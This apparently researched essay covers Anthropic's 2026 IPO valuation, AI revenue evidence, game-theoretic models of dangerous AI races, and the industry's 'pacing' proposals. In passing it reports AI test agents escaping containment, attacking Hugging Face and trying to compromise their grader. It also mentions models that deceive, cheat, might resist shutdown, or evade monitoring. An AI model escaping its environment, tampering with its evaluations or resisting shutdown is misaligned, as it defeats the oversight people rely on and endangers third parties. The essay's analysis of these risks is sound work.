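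Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation* summarises the fuller valuation that Damodaran published two days after the prospectus came out. He valued Anthropic's shares at $1.475 trillion, assuming revenue of $1 trillion by 2036 and a pre-tax margin of 27.5%. Tax at about 25% would leave a profit of about $206 billion, close to the figure in the example. In his best case, Anthropic is worth $4.04 trillion. In his worst, revenue reaches only $200 billion, the shares have a negative value, and the company fails. According to Asianet Newsable's *Aswath Damodaran Valued Anthropic At $77 A Share*, he later lowered his main estimate to $77 a share, partly because of higher computing costs, and said that being so close to the bankers' price "terrifies me".

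Investors have a nearer milestone in Anthropic's 2028 revenue. A Reuters report carried by Euronext is headlined *Anthropic IPO valuation hinges on $190-200 billion 2028 revenue forecast*. Nolan reported a similar figure as an ambition for the end of the decade, which would be much easier to reach. If Anthropic reaches $200 billion in 2028, its revenue will need to grow by only about 19% a year to reach $780 billion in 2036.

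But Anthropic is only one of many AI companies, and Damodaran calculated in August that together they would need revenue of about $5 trillion in ten years to justify their combined value. On Acemoglu's assumptions, employers will automate tasks whose labour costs about $800 billion a year in the United States and, if the proportion is the same elsewhere, about $2.9 trillion worldwide. The world economy will be bigger in ten years and AI companies will sell some things that don't replace labour, but employers will want to keep part of what they save. So if Acemoglu is right, AI investors as a group have probably paid too much. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, those labour costs are seven times as large, and $5 trillion looks attainable.

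### Sales, productivity and prices so far

Sales are the investors' best evidence. Anthropic's revenue was $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Even after growth slowed in the third quarter, revenue grew more in three months than the example requires in a year. By the end of October, annualised revenue had reached $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025 to 11,900 in September. Existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year before, though the five largest customers provided a quarter of revenue, as Damodaran noted from the prospectus.

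It is less clear what these customers are getting for their money. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson calculated in February that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade, and argued that companies were starting to see returns on their investments in AI (Fortune, 2026). At the time, forecasters expected GDP growth of 3.7% for the last quarter of 2025, but the official figure was 1.4%, partly because of a government shutdown. In *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* (carried by The Nightly), The Economist added that output has outgrown employment by at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950, so a gap like 2025's needs no special explanation. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, judged in March that gains from AI were beginning to show.

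All of this concerns 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's sales, so it is weak evidence about 2026. Acemoglu said in October that most companies using AI were still not seeing real gains. If that continues, some of them will presumably stop paying. Revenue includes spending by companies that are still experimenting, which is a poor guide to what they'll spend in ten years.

Falling prices are a more immediate threat. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar data reported by Yeni Şafak. A seller now has to process about 33 times as much text to bring in the same revenue. So far demand has more than kept up. Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even another 90% cut would not shrink total spending on AI if usage keeps growing at its present pace. OpenAI has said that its own price cuts increased usage.

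This is a good answer to the fear that revenue will collapse, but a weaker one to the fear about margins. A lab can sell far more text at lower prices and still make little profit if prices fall faster than the cost of computing. Downloadable models that are only a few months behind also limit how long a lab can charge extra for a given level of ability. ION Analytics describes a future in which most businesses settle for cheaper models and the leading labs compete for the few customers who need the best. It doubts that this smaller market could support Anthropic's forecast for 2028. The largest uncertainty in the valuation is probably whether customers will still pay for the best models when cheaper ones can handle nearly everything they need.

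### The bubble argument

Some critics think nothing in the numbers justifies these prices. New Constructs, a research firm, called Anthropic's listing "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility". Others compare them to the prices of internet companies in the late 1990s. Nolan reports that 199 internet stocks were worth a combined $450 billion in October 1999, with combined sales of $21 billion. That is about 21 times sales, almost the same as Anthropic's 22 (or 16, counting only existing shares).

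The usual reply is that Anthropic's business is in much better shape. Those 199 companies together lost about 30 cents per dollar of sales, while Anthropic's operating loss in the third quarter was about three cents per dollar. In June, The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026) also pointed out that Anthropic's revenue was more than doubling every quarter. Revenue is no longer growing that fast, and slower growth makes a company worth less, other things being equal.

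Investors seem unsure what Anthropic is worth. In early October, prospective buyers thought it might be worth as much as $2 trillion. By November, after the company had briefed them on its finances and the Nasdaq 100 index had fallen 6.4% in a day, some were considering $1.1 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*. Two weeks later, buyers asked for nearly seven times as many shares as were on sale. The business can't have changed that much in six weeks. When most of a company's value depends on profits ten years away, a small change in investors' mood can move the price by hundreds of billions of dollars.

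AI could be important even if its shares are in a bubble. The dot-com crash ruined many companies, but the internet still changed how people shop and work, and Amazon became one of the largest companies in the world. Brunicki expects a similar outcome for AI, in which some companies grow larger than any before them and many others "are going to go to zero". If AI shares crashed, the labs would have less money to spend, and progress might slow. But neither a crash nor high share prices would be good evidence of whether the warnings about AI are correct.

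### What the sales forecast and the warnings have in common

Anthropic's prospectus describes a future technology called "Powerful AI", which "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains". Such systems would work for weeks with little or no human involvement, and control robots and laboratory equipment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril* sets these promises beside the company's warnings that advanced models might resist shutdown or deceive people. The promises and the dangers depend on the same abilities, because a model that needs constant supervision can't replace an accounting department and is also unlikely to escape human control.

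Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic's business plan relies on AI that helps build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Many people who worry about catastrophic risk particularly fear this process, because capabilities might improve faster than anyone could check them.

Damodaran observes that the scenarios with the largest market for AI are also the ones in which the most people lose their jobs, including highly paid ones. When Amodei warned in an essay that AI would disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, ION Analytics called the essay "a terrific sales pitch".

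Still, someone can believe the forecast and doubt the warning, or the reverse. Both catastrophe and large profits require capable AI, but catastrophe also requires misuse or a failure of alignment, while large profits require customers who will pay well above cost. If competition pushed prices down far enough, AI could become very dangerous without making its developers rich. Investors could also buy Anthropic shares at $83 without believing in AGI. AI much less powerful than the kind the company warns about could justify that price, since $780 billion is only about 2% of the $40 trillion that Anthropic attributes to knowledge workers.

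It is harder to justify dismissing the warnings as science fiction if one accepts the $40 trillion as a realistic market. Acemoglu doubts that AI will soon do most office work, and people who share his doubts have a good reason to expect less danger from it in the near future. Investors who expect AI to do nearly all of that work need a different reason for confidence, such as evidence that developers can keep such systems under control.

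## Why a bigger prize can lead competitors to take less care

Economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of why a company with competitors might take large risks of causing a catastrophe, even though it would perish along with everyone else. They treat the race as a game in which each firm chooses its best response to what the others do, and they look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no firm would want to change on its own. Nobody knows the right numbers to put into these models, so they can't be used to estimate how likely a disaster is. But they can show which conditions make a race more dangerous, and a larger prize is often one of them.

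### Teams that can win by cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman), a 2013 technical report published in a journal in 2016, introduced the model that is the usual starting point. In the model, several teams are trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum called µ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everybody.

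For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.5. The less able team wins because it is less careful, and the chance of disaster is 80%.

Unlike a single developer, the teams also care who wins. Armstrong and his co-authors call this enmity, or e. At e = 0, a team is as happy for a rival to build a safe AI as to build one itself, and at e = 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

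When no team knows how capable any team is, including itself, a team that lowers its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely, but only if that team wins, which happens one time in n when there are n teams. Balancing the gain against the loss gives a safety level of s = µ/(en), so the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least as large as en. When e and µ are both 1, the risk is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Adding teams increases the danger because each team is less likely to win and cause a disaster, but lowering its safety still improves its chance of winning by just as much.

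A µ of 1 means that dropping every precaution gains a team as much as the whole difference between the least and the most capable team. If µ is 2, skill counts for more and recklessness for less. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived then give these risks of disaster:

| What teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
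| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less hostility between teams makes the race safer, but, more surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' capabilities makes it more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, because a more careful leader would tempt the second team to cut corners and overtake it. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of hostility, which has a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and full hostility, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities can't respond to a close race in this way.

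However, when hostility between teams is low and skill matters little, public knowledge of every team's capability can be safer than each team knowing only its own. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team with little need to cut corners.

The model doesn't include a dollar prize, but a bigger prize has the same effect as more enmity because it widens the gap between winning and losing. Suppose that winning brings a firm $10 billion, losing brings it nothing, and a disaster costs it $10 billion. Losing is then halfway between the best and worst outcomes, so e is 0.5, and two firms that know nothing about capabilities will choose complete safety if µ is 1. If the prize rises to $90 billion, e rises to 0.9 and the risk of disaster rises to 44%, because the $10 billion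 cost of a disaster is now small compared with the $90 billion a firm gives up by losing.

### More firms, and more money for each firm

In Armstrong's model, safety lowers a team's score directly. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms instead divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe.

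In one analysis, dividing the same total budget among more firms makes AGI arrive sooner and makes it more dangerous. Five firms with $20 billion each would spend more in total on speed than one firm with $100 billion. The single firm can take its time because it has no rivals, but each of the five may never get to use its safety work unless it also moves quickly.

Giving every firm more money always makes AGI arrive sooner, but its effect on safety reverses at what the paper calls a critical market size. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI when the market is below this size, and above it they still race to achieve AGI even though they expect to lose from it.

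Market size here almost certainly means the number of firms rather than their sales. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, reports that in their model extra resources may improve safety when there are fewer players. In a crowded race, by contrast, more money makes the outcome more dangerous. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting them, so they have room to work on both safety and new capabilities.

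Amodei argues that the money from Anthropic's listing would make it easier to do the right thing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model suggests he could be right if there are few enough competitors. Epoch AI counted five companies at the frontier in late 2025, but we can't use the model to judge whether five is few enough without realistic estimates of the prize and the danger. The result also applies to money that all the firms receive. If only one lab becomes richer, its rivals may respond by hurrying.

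Polborn (2025), one of the three economists, had earlier come to nearly the opposite conclusion about the number of firms in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In the paper's model, each player chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology more powerful and help the player win, but if anyone goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Players are most reckless when there are two of them, and more competitors make the race safer, provided that no player values winning more than it fears the catastrophe.

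In Polborn's example, the risk of catastrophe rises steadily as restrictions loosen. If the benefit of winning is a tenth of the harm from a catastrophe, and a player 10% less restrained than its only rival would win 57% of the time, the chance of catastrophe is about 6.7% with two players and 4.5% with five. Doubling the prize raises the two-player risk to 12%. With the original prize, that risk rises to 42% if being 10% less restrained wins 95% of the time, so even a small prize can cause a very dangerous race when slightly less restraint almost guarantees a win.

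The models give different results for the effect of adding competitors because they make different assumptions about whose carelessness can cause harm. Armstrong and his co-authors assume that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team's carelessness creates no risk if it loses. Polborn assumes that every player uses its technology and that the least restrained player determines the danger for everyone. A reckless player then bears the full added risk however many rivals it has, but more rivals make it less likely to win. Neither assumption fits AI companies exactly. Polborn's is closer in one respect, because several labs release models at the same time and any of these could in principle cause harm. But if one lab reached much more powerful AI well before the others, its precautions would matter most.

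### Why a firm might join a race that it expects to lose by

It sounds irrational to race for something with a negative expected value. An invented example shows why it needn't be.

In a hypothetical race, two firms are competing for a prize of $3 trillion, and a third is deciding whether to join. If it does, each firm has an equal chance of winning. A catastrophe would cost each firm's owners the equivalent of $50 trillion, including the value they put on their own lives. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if the third firm stays out and 11% if it enters. In trillions of dollars, the third firm's expected payoff is (0.89 × 3/3) − (0.11 × 50) = −4.61 if it enters and −0.10 × 50 = −5.0 if it stays out. Its expected loss is therefore $390 billion smaller if it enters.

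The firm's owners would much prefer that nobody raced at all. But staying out would lower the risk of catastrophe by only one percentage point, and would mean giving up a one-in-three chance of $3 trillion. Dziuda explains why firms in her model keep racing in the same way. They would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not they took part, so they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

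The extra percentage point costs the third firm's owners $500 billion in expected losses, which they take into account. It costs the owners of the other two firms just as much and also endangers everyone who owns no part of any AI company. Economists would call the danger that one lab's speed creates for everyone else a hazard externality, which the lab ignores because it falls on others.

A bigger prize makes the firm willing to add more danger. With $3 trillion at stake, it would enter if entering raised the chance of catastrophe to no more than about 11.8%. With $6 trillion at stake, it would accept a chance of up to about 13.5%.

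People often call such a race a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post from 2026, disputes this and invites readers to try their own estimates of the danger. If the chance of catastrophe were above about 5.7%, the third firm would expect to lose by racing even if it had no rivals and could win the whole $3 trillion. Above that level, it would race only because others did, and might stop if it were confident that they would stop too. Below it, the firm would want to race even without rivals, so trust alone would not be enough to stop it. Models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan examine when competitors might restrain each other.

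Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a more extreme version, in which holding back doesn't reduce the danger at all. Two players, which could be countries or companies, are deciding when to deploy AGI. Whoever goes first pays an investment cost I and wins a prize V, of which the other player gets a share S. The AGI is safe with probability π. If it is unsafe, both players lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

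- going first: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- going second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever V is greater than I/((1 − 2S)π), but it has a positive expected value only if V is greater than (I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − S)π). If the prize, V, lies between these two amounts, players deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

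Suppose, again with invented figures, that the investment costs $100 billion, the AGI has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe costs each player $10 trillion, and the winner takes everything. Each player will try to deploy first if the prize exceeds about $111 billion, but can expect to gain only if it exceeds $1.22 trillion. If the catastrophe costs $20 trillion instead, the prize must exceed $2.33 trillion for a player to expect a gain, but each will still race for anything above about $111 billion. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which players race at an expected loss, without deterring them from racing. Tan infers that even a serious accident would not stop the race unless it led governments to change the players' incentives.

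A very large prize takes the players out of the suicide region because deployment becomes a good bet for them, though it may still be a bad bet for others. Tan calculates what would be best for the two players together but leaves out the rest of the world, which would share the danger and might get little of the prize.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying immediately if the first player doesn't. In Tan's model, safety research improves with time, so if both players waited, π would rise and both would be safer. Tan discusses a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of going first. Tan argues that the results differ because the players in that study choose before the race begins, while players already in a race have to assume that the rival will keep accelerating. That assumption seems too strong as a general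 rule, since companies in a race can still talk, watch each other and change their plans.

It also matters that both players suffer equally. *Information Hazards in AI Races* mentions an argument that armies have seldom used biological weapons because these are quite likely to infect the side that uses them. A danger that falls mainly on whoever is careless doesn't cancel out, so self-interest explains restraint more easily than when the careless and the careful face the same danger.

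If a player thinks it is safer than its rival, the danger gives it an extra reason to hurry. Tan calls this the saviour premium, which equals D multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities of safety. With the same invented figures, a firm that thinks its own AGI is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 85% expects to avoid $500 billion in losses by going first. That is more than the investment costs, so the firm would race even if the prize were worth nothing.

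This resembles the argument that careful developers need to be among the leaders, and Tan cites remarks by Amodei, Musk and Altman as examples of it. If a firm really is safer, the world may be better off when it wins. But several rivals can each sincerely believe they are the safest, and at most one can be right. If they all hurry for this reason, each may deploy a less safe system than it would have built with more time.

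### Sharing the prize

If a big private prize makes a race dangerous, one remedy is to shrink the prize. In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. The proposal's main aim was to distribute the benefits of AI more fairly, but the promise could also make companies less desperate to win.

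*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, by Bova, Müller and Harack, adds to Armstrong's model a promise that the winner will donate part of its prize to good causes. Everyone values those causes to some extent, so the promise shrinks the difference between winning and losing, which has the same effect as reducing enmity.

In the case where two teams didn't know anyone's capability, and e and µ were both 1, the risk of disaster was 50%. If the winner must donate half its prize, and each team values a donated dollar half as much as a dollar it keeps, the risk falls to 25%. Each team's expected payoff also rises by half, because a disaster is less likely to destroy the prize and the loser gets some satisfaction from the donations. If teams value a donated dollar at 20 cents, the risk falls only to 40%, and the added safety doesn't make up for what they give up, so they have no selfish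 reason to sign. Companies will therefore accept a clause more readily if they value the causes it funds.

Bova and colleagues find that joining would benefit companies in a wide range of cases, and more often when the race is more dangerous. Because a company may prefer to stay out while others sign, the researchers propose that the clause take effect only if every competitor joins. In their model, companies that sign early rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead.

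It is harder to be sure that the winner would pay, because a company with the most powerful technology in the world might be able to obstruct any court that tried to enforce its promise. The companies in the model have a strong interest in making the promise credible, but they may not find a way to do it.

Tan's version of the clause gives money to the losing player instead of to good causes. With Tan's formula and the same invented figures, the loser would have to receive about 48% of the prize for the players to wait as long as would be best for them jointly. If the money went to causes that neither player cared about, the winner would have to give away about 95%, so a token donation would do little in such an extreme race. Tan also proposes that a company should forfeit a large deposit if it deploys AGI without an independent safety certificate, which would make rushing more expensive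 without changing the prize.

### How well the assumptions fit AI companies

Nearly all these models are based on the assumption that making AI safer slows its development. It clearly can, and a lab that delays a release for more tests may lose customers. Anthropic has warned investors that its safety measures could slow it down. But some safety work makes an AI system more useful. Customers want an agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their files, so a lab can sell this sort of alignment. They are much less able to judge whether a lab has prevented a rare catastrophe, so the lab gains little competitive advantage from doing so.

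The conclusions depend on the size of the cost. In Armstrong's model, two teams with full enmity and no information choose complete safety once µ reaches 2, and five teams do so once it reaches 5. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, an online essay, starts with a simple race between two players with equal resources, then relaxes some of the unrealistic assumptions behind its result and gets a different one. So competition need not lead to recklessness, even among selfish firms.

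The results of most of the models also depend on the winner taking much more than the others. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) gives several reasons why an early lead might last. Users generate data that improves a model, and the better model attracts more users. A lab can also use its best model to help build the next, and customers find it hard to switch once an AI agent has learned their habits.

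The top AI labs have so far held only short leads over one another and over downloadable models, so it is doubtful that the first company to reach some milestone will keep the whole market. Companies are still under pressure to hurry. If customers move quickly to whichever model is best, a slight advantage can be worth a great deal for a few months, and another race will soon follow. A lab whose AI could greatly speed up its own research might also gain a lasting lead.

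Expecting a large prize can keep competitors racing even if the actual prize is smaller. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the AI boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the revenue, and finds that firms invest more than the benefit to society justifies. *Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and a co-author, argues that countries and companies that favour racing overestimate the gains from winning and underestimate the risks. If this is right, some competitors could slow down out of self-interest, but they would first have to be convinced that they had misjudged the race.

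Competition can also make firms too slow. Choi and colleagues consider two firms that can release an AI system immediately or test it privately first. If the firms' technologies are similar and private tests are unreliable, each may prefer to wait and learn from the other's mistakes. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to holding back too much. Once the chance is high enough, neither firm releases at first, as they would if they cooperated, and each decides later based on its tests. This differs from Tan's result mainly because a firm that stays out isn't harmed by its rival's accident. The model probably suits failures that a company can be sued for and fix afterwards. It is less suitable for human extinction, which would also harm the cautious firm and could not be reversed.

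Finally, Armstrong's model and Tan's basic one assume that everyone agrees about how dangerous the technology is, but AI companies disagree about this. A lab that thinks catastrophe is practically impossible will see little reason to slow down, even without competition. Its rivals may be frightened and still feel that they have to keep up. In Polborn's model, players can differ in how much they want to win compared with how much they fear a catastrophe. The player with the least fear relative to its ambition determines how careful everyone is. The others choose the same level of risk because being more careful would make them lose the contest without making anyone safer.

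## Whether competing companies could slow down together

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic asked the whole AI industry to deliberately slow gains in AI capability so that safety work could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called this "pacing". Labs would keep training models, but they would take the time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would check that they had.

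Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that, since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face in July. According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight for companies that might join such a scheme, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

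Amodei had seen little point in the pause that campaigners proposed in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Today's models sometimes deceive and cheat, so researchers can study how this happens. He thought an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the danger.

His plan begins with embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work in a lab, with access like an employee's, and check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic promised to admit them whatever its rivals did. Next, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the speed of unchecked progress. Governments would help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

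*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Altman wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" (Republic World, *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*). But in the days that followed, none of the companies named a model it would delay. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* noted that slowing down could still mean anything from an extra week of testing to six months between major models.

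### What Anthropic and OpenAI proposed in November

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) became more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a US law based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing itself. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, public agencies or licensed testers could block the training or release of a model, and a lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from being sued, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

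A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. It calls for limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. The limits could rise as safety techniques improve, and a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before it passed each one. At the first limit, the main test would be whether people can still monitor what the model is doing. OpenAI wants labs to share these standards so that the more careful ones don't fall behind. But, as Diario TI points out, the proposal has no figure for the first limit, no body to check compliance, and no penalty for breaking the rules. It also relies on agreement among companies, whereas Amodei wants legislation.

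OpenAI would measure a model's intelligence mainly by its perplexity, which shows how well the model predicts text. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 10 means that the model predicts the next piece of text about as well as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. Specialists often quote the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss because it applies to the first stage of training.

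Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the disclosure of OpenAI's figures but objected to basing a limit on them. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not reflect what a model learns later from rewards. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives his comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of 0.876 and o3 had 0.902, so a limit set between the two would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Yet o3 was more capable, scoring 149 against 137 on an index that Anthropic uses. Kaplan also worries that labs could manipulate the measure, and that a limit on pretraining would push them to rely more on rewards, which can teach a model to cheat if badly designed. He would combine several measures, including direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring.

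Mowshowitz adds in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that labs' perplexity scores are hard to compare because labs divide text into pieces differently and train on different data. He still considers the measure useful. These differences are a reason not to rely on perplexity alone, and OpenAI had proposed using it alongside other evaluations.

### Do the leaders need anyone's permission?

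David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, answered Amodei and Altman on 13 September with a post that Townhall (2026) quotes. "Go ahead", he wrote. Sacks argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down if their unreleased models frighten them. He added that they would have selfish reasons to do so, since customers dislike unpredictable models and a serious cyberattack could expose the companies to huge lawsuits. If they insisted on getting their preferred regulations first, he would take it as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests.

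Sacks is right that a lab can slow down by itself. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, at what it called "a real competitive cost", and Anthropic later delayed a training run. But lawsuits are a weak deterrent to the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth and may not survive a catastrophe. It is also unclear how long a lab would hold back if its rivals did not. OpenAI complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other labs applied similar standards. Two economic models from the autumn of 2026 examine this problem.

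### When two rivals might restrain each other

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask whether two firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without government intervention. In their model, each firm can see how far its rival has got and can change its own speed at any time, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, the level of capability that alignment research and public institutions can cope with, rises at a steady speed g, between 0 and 1.

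There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either goes above it, both face a chance of disaster per unit of time, called the hazard, which can grow as the leading firm gets further ahead of safety. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it develops at full speed, minus a rate β if its rival does the same, where α is larger than β. If both race, their profits therefore grow at α − β. If both pace themselves, staying exactly level with the threshold, profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but nobody faces any danger. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β) to growth in exchange for the hazard. Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

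λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing hazard does.

In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, α is 2, β is 1, g is 0.5, the effective hazard is 0.9, and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. Racing adds 0.5 to growth, which is less than the hazard of 0.9, so pacing is better. For each dollar of a firm's current rate of profit, its future profits are worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 if both firms pace and 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.345 if both race.

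With these values of α, β and g, the firms' behaviour depends on the effective hazard as follows:

- Below 0.5, permanent pacing is impossible. A firm that abandons it and races will do at least as well as it would in a joint race, whatever its rival does, and that is better than pacing.
- From 0.5 to 1, either outcome can last. The upper limit is (1 − g)α. If each firm expects the other to hold back, and to race forever if it is betrayed, both hold back. If each expects the other to race, both race.
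- Above 1, racing in all circumstances no longer makes sense. A firm that is ahead gains by staying at the threshold for a while, even if its rival never slows down.

Sacks's advice is most doubtful in the middle range, where both firms would prefer to pace but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a firm with a small lead waits for its rival to catch up, but the rival keeps racing. The firm ends up with 0.340, slightly less than the 0.345 it would have had by racing from the start.

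Unlike Tan's players, who assume that the rival will go ahead regardless, Fudenberg and Koh's firms can watch each other and respond, so greater danger makes restraint easier. But the danger may have to be very high. If racing made both firms' profits grow 10 percentage points a year faster than pacing, they would race unless the chance of disaster was at least about 10% a year. Most people would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk. The firms consider only their own losses, and Fudenberg and Koh note that they would slow down more readily if they also considered everyone else's.

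Faster safety research also favours pacing, because companies then give up less growth to stay level with safety. Patience favours it too, at least when the hazard increases during a race. A lab with computing bills as large as Anthropic's may have to act like an impatient firm even if its managers would rather wait.

Firms may also try to slow down too late. If capabilities are already far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of little growth and continuing danger, so the firms race even under the strategy that Fudenberg and Koh call pacing.

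### Why secrecy makes restraint harder

So far, each firm could see immediately if the other sped up. In reality, labs often use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and deploying it. The rival sees the model only when it is deployed. A firm can cheat throughout the delay and build a lead that its rival can't take away after finding out.

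In the example, with a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.40. Cheating is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately and almost 0.417 if the delay is very long. By the paper's formula, cheating becomes the better choice once the delay exceeds about 0.6 units of time. In the middle range of effective hazard, firms can therefore sustain restraint only if they detect cheating soon enough. Secrecy makes no difference outside that range, because pacing can last despite any delay when the effective hazard is higher and can never last when it is lower.

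This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, even though admitting them doesn't slow a lab down. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an evaluator could shorten the delay by tracking a lab's internal progress. Rivals would have to learn something about how capable the unreleased models are for this to work, and a report that the lab was following its safety rules would not be enough. OpenAI's perplexity figures are more useful here, despite their faults, because they include a model it had not released.

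### Three labs and a common speed limit

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much competition might speed up an AI race. The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each choose a fixed share of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. If no catastrophe occurs, a lab that reaches the end of this period earlier has a better chance of winning a commercial prize.

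In Gan's model, three racing labs get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximises their combined value, they would take 69 months and the probability would fall to 6%. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from data. Gan also assumed that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and set the strength of the contest to match. The 69 months and the 6% are calculated from these assumptions.

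The labs go faster than the common rule for two reasons. Each month a lab saves improves its chance of beating the others to the prize. Each lab also bears only a third of the danger that its speed creates for the three of them (the hazard externality).

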